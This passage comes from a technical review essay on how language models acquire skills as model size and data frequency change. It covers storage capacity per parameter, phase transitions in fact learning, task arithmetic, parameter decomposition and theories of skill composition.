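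Random overlap is consistent with the idea that width reduces interference, since less overlap means less interference. But it would be a different mechanism from the one in the regression-mixture model, where the common tasks' gradients weaken as the network learns those tasks. Cosine similarity does not measure gradient size, so it cannot test for that weakening.

Chance also does not explain why the average similarity in the 20M model is 0.10 instead of zero. A positive similarity means that a small step of plain gradient descent on ordinary text also lowers the task loss. Forgetting requires a negative similarity, which about 13% of batches would have if the values are normally distributed with a mean of 0.10 and a spread of 0.09. Huang and colleagues count any nonzero similarity as interference, so their measurement shows that the small model's gradients are less separate, but not that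 training on ordinary text usually makes the model worse at the task.

The task's own signal is easier to interpret. When a batch contained 100 comparison examples, the similarity between its full gradient and the task direction was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1B model, clearly above the level expected by chance, and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model, close to that level. In the 20M model, the similarity varied widely between batches whether or not the task was present.

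### What 50,000 steps can show

The small models had plenty of ordinary text. Each model was trained on 210 billion tokens, or about 30,000 per parameter for the smallest and about 45 for the largest, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. But with one comparison example per batch, each was trained on only about 50,000 examples of the task.

A loss can fall suddenly after a long plateau, as in grokking and the parity tasks. Training in the regression-mixture model was extended tenfold, and there was also a proof that more data would not help. The OLMo experiments had neither, so they show that small models failed within this training budget but leave open whether they would fail on unlimited data. All five model sizes also used the same initial learning rate, although small models often train better with a higher one.

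Huang and colleagues describe the OLMo results as supporting evidence and their explanation as partial. A fuller account, they say, would also cover what a network can represent and how efficiently it uses data. They did not test models larger than 4B, much longer training, or extreme task frequencies. They varied only frequency in these experiments because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They claim in their abstract that only larger models learn tasks that are infrequent and complex, but two invented tasks provide little evidence about complexity.

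### Thresholds for learning biographies

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing unlimited data in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models with the Pythia architecture on a mix of web text and invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer in varied wording. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right answer.

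Accuracy rose abruptly as the share of biographies in the data increased. A model with 70 million parameters trained on 320,000 biographies learned almost none of them when biographies made up 25% of the tokens or less, and improved steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy at 30% and 80% accuracy at 40%. When Gu and colleagues kept the share constant and increased model size, accuracy rose just as sharply, from near zero to above 60%.

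Longer training did not help at a share of 20%. The researchers trained the 70M model 16 times as long, on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. They trained the 410M model four times as long, which included each biography about 200 times. Both models still learned almost none of the biographies. At higher shares, the 70M model learned well over half of the same 320,000 biographies, so it had enough capacity for them.

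Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a competition for storage. Let r be the share of biographies in the data, p the frequency of each fact within them, and M the amount of information the model can store, in bits. Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the total loss by rp. If the loss on web text falls as A/M^a, one more bit about the web lowers the total loss by

(1 − r) × aA/M^(a+1)

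As long as the second number is larger, the model does best to use none of its storage on the biographies. All the facts appear equally often, so they all become worth storing at the same point, which produces the jump in accuracy. If their frequencies varied, the model would learn them one after another, and accuracy would rise more smoothly.

For a single fact, this gives a minimum frequency proportional to 1/M^(a+1). To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 1.5. They measured the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80% in models of different sizes. This threshold fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 1.15, compared with the 1.28 predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured exponent, doubling a model's size lets it learn facts about 2.2 times as rare.

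The quantization model predicts the same relationship, because the rarest skill that fits in N parameters has a frequency proportional to N^(−α), where α is the size exponent plus one. The experiment therefore supports models in which capacity goes to the most valuable information first. This explanation does not depend on forgetting, which the theory of Gu and colleagues leaves out.

The threshold also appeared for a task that models could not solve by storing individual answers. Gu and colleagues mixed in examples of calculating the slope between two points. The coordinates ranged from 0 to 99, which allows almost 100 million different questions. Accuracy again jumped as the model or the share of slope examples grew.

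The 410M model learned more biographies when some were removed from its training data. When all 1.28 million shared a fixed part of the data, it learned almost none. Keeping only 25% or 50% of them made each one more frequent and raised accuracy to 24% and 37%, respectively. With 62.5% kept, accuracy fell back to nearly zero. For real Wikipedia biographies, adding compact versions of the main facts, equal to 10% of the biographies' original length, quadrupled the number of facts learned. Like adding examples instead of parameters, as Huang and colleagues advise, this works by raising frequency, but it needs no extra space in the mixture.

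Evidence from natural text is less controlled but points the same way. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how common facts were, and found that larger models in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families could generally recall rarer facts. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, counted how often facts appeared in the training text itself. Most of the models they trained on the same data did similarly well on common facts but differed on rare ones. These models differed in architecture as well as size, so size was not the only possible cause.

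### How much a parameter can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage directly by training small models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits that no rule could predict. The paper measured how many bits a trained model saved in compressing these sequences. With more sequences, the total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best weights.

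Other measurements give lower values. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which the amount a model stored about invented facts depended on how often it saw them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates storage from random labels in a different family of transformers.

| What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
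|---|---|
| Random tokens, with 32-bit parameters | 3.8 |
| Random tokens, with 16-bit parameters | 3.5 |
| Invented facts, seen 1,000 times each | 2 |
| Invented facts, seen 100 times each | 1 |
| Random labels | 0.8 |

Storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which supports the quantization model's assumption that every skill uses a fixed number of parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a biography containing 50 bits would take 25 parameters, so a network would run out of storage long before it had more biographies than parameters. This makes the underparametrized case of the Geometry model unlikely for facts of this size, though not for facts of a single bit.

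Limited storage also cannot by itself explain why the small OLMo models failed. Storing the hidden order of 100 tokens takes log₂(100!), or about 525 bits, and the smallest model can store 14 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

The competition for storage gives a more plausible reason. None of these papers makes the following estimate, which applies the rule of Gu and colleagues to the comparison task. Knowing the hidden order lowers the loss on each answer by up to 0.69, so storing it is worthwhile if

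f × 0.69/525 > aA/(2N^(a+1))

where f is the frequency of the task per token. The right side is the benefit of one more bit about ordinary text, with the standard Chinchilla constants and 2 bits per parameter.

| Model | Estimated examples needed per batch |
|---|---|
| 4M | 150 |
| 20M | 23 |
| 300M | 0.7 |
| 1B | 0.14 |
| 4B | 0.02 |

The estimate predicts that with one example per batch, the 300M model and larger ones should learn the order, while the 20M and 4M models should not. This fits the results, since smaller models did worse at that frequency. But at 10 examples per batch, the 4M and 20M models did about as well as the larger ones, which is better than the estimate predicts. The Chinchilla constants come from different data and mostly larger models, so the numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

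### When more tasks help a small model

Extra tasks sometimes make a skill easier to learn, so competition cannot explain every case. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on ListOps, a set of nested operations on lists of numbers. Adding numbers modulo n was the hardest operation to learn, but models needed fewer parameters to learn it when the training data also included finding the maximum and the median.

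The order of training also mattered. Models that were too small to learn addition when trained on it alone could learn it after first training on maximum and median, so they had enough parameters for addition even though training on it alone had failed. Some small OLMo models might fail for the same reason. If so, a better sequence of tasks could help them without making the models larger or the skill more frequent in the training data.

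The models' activations suggest that the extra tasks helped them learn numerical structure. After joint training, the vectors for the numbers reflected this structure and clearly separated odd from even. Models trained only on addition showed little of it and may have been memorizing answers. They also relied more on their feedforward layers, whereas jointly trained models relied more on attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens.

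In the regression-mixture model, no two tasks share a feature, so extra tasks can only take up capacity. Allowing shared features, which have higher utility, would explain why joint training helps. It would not explain why learning maximum and median first helps, because that benefit depends on the path training takes. The prerequisite skills of Liu and colleagues come closer to describing that benefit.

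In *Why is A+B Better Than B?*, Nguyen, Huang and colleagues model a target task and an extra task as finding routes through the same network of points. The extra task helps most when neither task's training data covers the whole route needed for the target task but the two together do. The penalty for training on the target task alone grows exponentially with the length of the missing part. Unrelated web text would rarely fill such a gap for an invented comparison task, which may be why the OLMo experiments showed competition while ListOps showed cooperation.

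## Whether language models contain separable skills

Ordinary text, unlike an invented task, comes with no list of the skills it requires. The skill models still assume that text requires distinct skills, each with a definite frequency, and most also assume that each example requires exactly one skill.

### Grouping tokens by gradient

Michaud and colleagues tried to extract a list of skills from the model itself. They reasoned that if a network predicts two tokens in the same way, the losses on those tokens should have similar gradients. They calculated the gradient for each token, measured the angle between every pair, and used a clustering algorithm to group the tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions.

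The calculation takes a lot of computing power, so they used only 10,000 tokens and the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They chose tokens to which the model gave a probability of more than 90%, and left out tokens it could have copied from a repeated phrase. Their examples come from a run with 400 clusters, or 25 tokens per cluster on average.

Many of the clusters made sense, though not all. Most contained a single token, usually predicted for a consistent reason, but one contained whatever number came next in a numbered sequence. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", another contained commas after phrases such as "One day", and a third contained the quotation marks that open speech.

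Michaud and colleagues then checked whether cluster sizes follow a power law. There is no obviously correct number of clusters, so they tried many and fitted a line along the outer edge of the resulting curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, cluster size fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. The quantization model predicts 1.083, based on how the Pythia models' loss falls as the models get larger. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two numbers are compatible.

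This is a weak test because a data exponent between 1.04 and 1.44 would fit size exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both the Chinchilla value and the much smaller Pythia value. When the researchers applied the method to multitask sparse parity with a true exponent of 1.4, they got about 1.1. The sample of tokens also mostly leaves out rare skills that the small model has yet to learn, because a small model rarely predicts a token confidently without the relevant skill.

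Clustering also places every token in one group, as if each needed a single skill. Michaud and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one size, as it does on a parity subtask. More often, it fell at several sizes. They call the first kind of token *monogenic* and the second *polygenic*, after traits that depend on one gene or on many. But neither gradual improvement on a token nor a smooth total loss is evidence of discrete skills. And with only one training run per model size, some of the sudden drops could be noise.

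### Adding and subtracting skills

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, is evidence that skills correspond to directions in parameter space. It starts from a pretrained model with parameters θ_pre. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on one task, changes the parameters to θ_task. The difference is the *task vector*:

τ = θ_task − θ_pre

Ilharco and colleagues found that adding several task vectors to the pretrained model produces one model that can do all the tasks fairly well. Subtracting a task vector makes the model worse at that task, with little effect on other tasks.

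The Geometry model assumes that skills add up in this way, but it measures them from the parameters before any training. Task vectors start from a model that has already learned most of what it knows, and fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly. For small changes, any smooth function f of the parameters is approximately linear:

f(θ + τ_1 + τ_2) ≈ f(θ) + (gradient of f) · τ_1 + (gradient of f) · τ_2

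The effects of two small changes to a model's weights add up whether or not pretraining stored skills as separate directions. This does not explain why one task vector hardly disturbs another task, but that may be because even random directions barely overlap in a space with millions of dimensions. Task arithmetic also cannot identify individual skills, because the experimenter chooses the task, and a vector for a whole dataset could combine hundreds of skills.

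### Skills that need other skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested a case where skills build on each other. They extended multitask sparse parity so that several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is then the parity of all the corresponding task bits. Four simple subtasks used four task bits each, so the composite task with all four control bits on required the parity of 16 bits.

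When the training data contained the simple subtasks and the composite task in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 learned it. Each batch had the same number of composite examples in both cases, so their frequency cannot explain the difference. A second hidden layer also helped. With only one, 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and they took much longer. Perhaps the second layer helps because the network can compute the four simple parities in the first layer and combine them in the second.

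The researchers call this task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real data. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found something similar with less artificial tasks. Small transformers answered seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities without seeing the coordinates. They could not learn one of the tasks, deciding whether two line segments between cities cross, on its own, but they learned it alongside any one of the other six. Park suggests that the model learns a map of the cities from the other tasks and can then use it for the crossing task.

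### Removing a skill

If each skill had its own neurons, we could remove a skill by removing its neurons. The *narrow AI* paper tried this with networks that had learned two unrelated composite tasks. The researchers removed the neurons that mattered least to the first task, then briefly retrained the network on that task. Even after removing as many neurons as they could while preserving the first task, they could often recover some ability on the second. The amount of overlap between the neurons used for the two tasks depended heavily on the random starting weights.

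Further training can separate the skills. The researchers trained the network on the first task while penalizing the total size of each neuron's weights, which pushes whole neurons toward zero. They could then remove more neurons and could no longer recover the second task at all.

They also removed neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to make a smaller model that predicts Python code. After some retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that appeared least important for Python. This suggests that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons. But the retraining might have hidden a difference, and the researchers acknowledge that a better way of choosing neurons might have worked. Predicting Python code also probably draws on many skills.

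Skills can be spread over many neurons and still be separable. In the Geometry model, for example, each skill's direction involves nearly every parameter.

### Splitting the weights into components

Several research groups have tried to find such directions in trained networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) assumed that a network's parameters are approximately a sum of vectors, one for each of its mechanisms. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation the method needs and made it less sensitive to its settings, but applied it only to slightly larger networks.

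*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reported the first decomposition of a full language model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters. The method splits the model's weight matrices into simple components, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. The components must add up to the original weights, and only a few should matter for any given input. Removing any combination of the rest should leave the output nearly unchanged, even if an adversary picks the combination that does the most damage.

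Many of the components had recognizable roles. For example, two together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". Components in the attention layers typically spanned several attention heads, the parallel units within such a layer, so the boundaries between mechanisms did not match those of the architecture. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project with the same model, fine-tuning only the one component specific to German improved results. More tests like this would help show whether the components are real parts of the network.

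The method assumes that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues note that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. If the method succeeds, it therefore shows that a network can be described as separate parts, but other descriptions may work equally well.

It is also unclear how well the method scales. In a forum post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called it more or less ready for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried the method on one weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. They showed another language model four examples that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 62%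 of the time on components from their own method, which ties each component to a feature in the activations.

Cao and colleagues scaled up to a model with eight billion parameters, but they too decomposed only one of its matrices. They also dropped the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because it did not improve their results. Their odd-one-out score measures whether people could make sense of a component, which is weaker evidence than an intervention. Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

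### Texts that need several skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume, contrary to the quantization model, that every text needs k skills, drawn at random from a large list. Competence at a skill is the share of texts needing it that the model understands, as measured by multiple-choice questions, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. The theory takes the fall in loss from the scaling law instead of describing training, and assumes that mistakes on the questions closely track the reducible part of the loss.

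Suppose the model makes mistakes on a share θ of the texts. These mistakes could be concentrated on a few skills, but only up to a point, because each text involves k skills at random. At most a share α of the skills can have an error rate above βθ if

k × θ × D > H(θ)

Here α is a share of skills, not the data exponent. H(θ) measures the number of ways to choose the texts with mistakes. D measures how unlikely a given choice is to involve those skills β times as often as chance would predict. If the inequality holds, this improbability outweighs the number of choices, so almost certainly no choice involves those skills that often.

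For example, with eight skills per text and mistakes on 10% of texts, at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of 31% or less. With mistakes on 5% of texts, the limit falls to 16%.

The main prediction is that halving the loss gives pairs of skills the guarantee that single skills had before. If the texts are joined at random into pairs, a model that makes mistakes on 5% of single texts makes them on at most 10% of the joined texts. Each joined text needs 2k skills, which form k pairs. Treating each pair as one skill gives the same problem as before, with mistakes on 10% of texts. Halving the loss again extends the guarantee to groups of four skills.

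Arora and Goyal estimate that the reducible loss halves when model size and data both grow tenfold. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at 10,000 individual skills, a larger one trained on 10 trillion tokens should be good at most groups of eight. There are about 10³² such groups, so the model cannot have seen most of them in training.

If each text needed several skills instead of one, the quantization model would predict that a network has all the skills it needs for fewer texts. In the earlier example with α = 1.5, a network that has learned the 100 most common skills has the right one for 92% of examples. If each text needed five independent skills, the network would have all five for only 67% of texts.

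The theory guarantees competence only on texts like those in the training data, and it assumes that skills occur together at random. Because real skills do not occur together at random, some combinations may be much rarer than the theory predicts. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses a similar network of skills and texts but adds prerequisites. In that theory, a model can combine two skills only if they appear together often enough in the training data, and in enough different contexts. Testing models on pairs of skills that almost never share a text would be a good way to compare the two theories.

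The existing tests are indirect. Arora and Goyal asked chatbots to write short passages using several named skills, and found that the chatbots did worse when the list included rarer skills. Skill-Mix, a later test from 2023 that both researchers worked on, drew the skills at random from a list. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at a time, which suggests that it could produce combinations it had never seen. But these tests involve writing, whereas the theory concerns understanding, and they do not measure whether competence at pairs improves at the predicted rate. The parity experiments do not settle the matter either. When networks saw only composite examples, their loss never fell, and the theory predicts nothing about combinations until the loss falls.

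### One sentence, three lists of skills

All these accounts need a way to decide where one skill ends and another begins. The decomposition methods do not provide one, because the researchers set the number of components. Cao and colleagues used 24,576 components for a matrix in GPT-2 Small and 36,864 for each of the larger models.

Another approach would be to count two abilities as one skill if learning something through one makes it available to the other, but this gives no clear answer when transfer goes only one way, as it did in Park's city experiments. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on 100 invented cities, introducing them mainly through one task at a time. The model could use the cities in every task after learning them through questions about angles, but only for distances after learning them through questions about distances.

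Arora and Goyal discuss a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd made famous: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand it, a reader has to work out that "they" means the councilmen. We can describe the skills this requires in at least three reasonable ways.

1. **By type of knowledge.** The reader needs to resolve pronouns, interpret "because", and know how officials treat protests. This is close to Arora and Goyal's own list.
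2. **By rule.** People usually refuse requests because of their own fears, so the reader needs only to match a motive to the person who acted. This works without knowing anything about protests.
3. **By fact.** The reader needs to know that councils refuse permits for demonstrations because they fear violence. Michaud and colleagues' definition of a quantum includes retrieving a single fact.

The table gives invented counts for a collection of a million sentences.

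| Division | Sentences that need each skill | Frequency of the rarest skill |
|---|---|---|
| By type of knowledge | Pronouns 300,000; "because" 10,000; officials and protests 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| By rule | Matching motives to actors 4,000 | 1 in 250 |
| By fact | Councils, permits and violence 5 | 1 in 200,000 |

Suppose that 2,000 sentences require conjugating a French verb and 20 require knowing the capital of Chad. If a network learns skills in order of frequency, then under the first division it will understand Winograd's sentence after it learns the French verbs but before it learns the capital of Chad. Under the second, it will understand the sentence before it learns either, and under the third, after it learns both. If learning time is proportional to 1/p, understanding the sentence will take 800 times as long under the third division as under the second. Understanding could improve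 in three stages under the first division, but would improve in a single jump under the other two.

How skills are divided can change the data exponent. Splitting every skill into ten equal parts would not change it, because the list would only get longer. But suppose α = 2 and the skill at rank i splits into i equal parts. Each part then has a frequency proportional to i^(−3) and a rank of about i²/2, so the new list has α = 1.5. If every item on either list took the same number of parameters, then for the same text the quantization model would predict a size exponent of 1 from the first list and 0.5 from the second.
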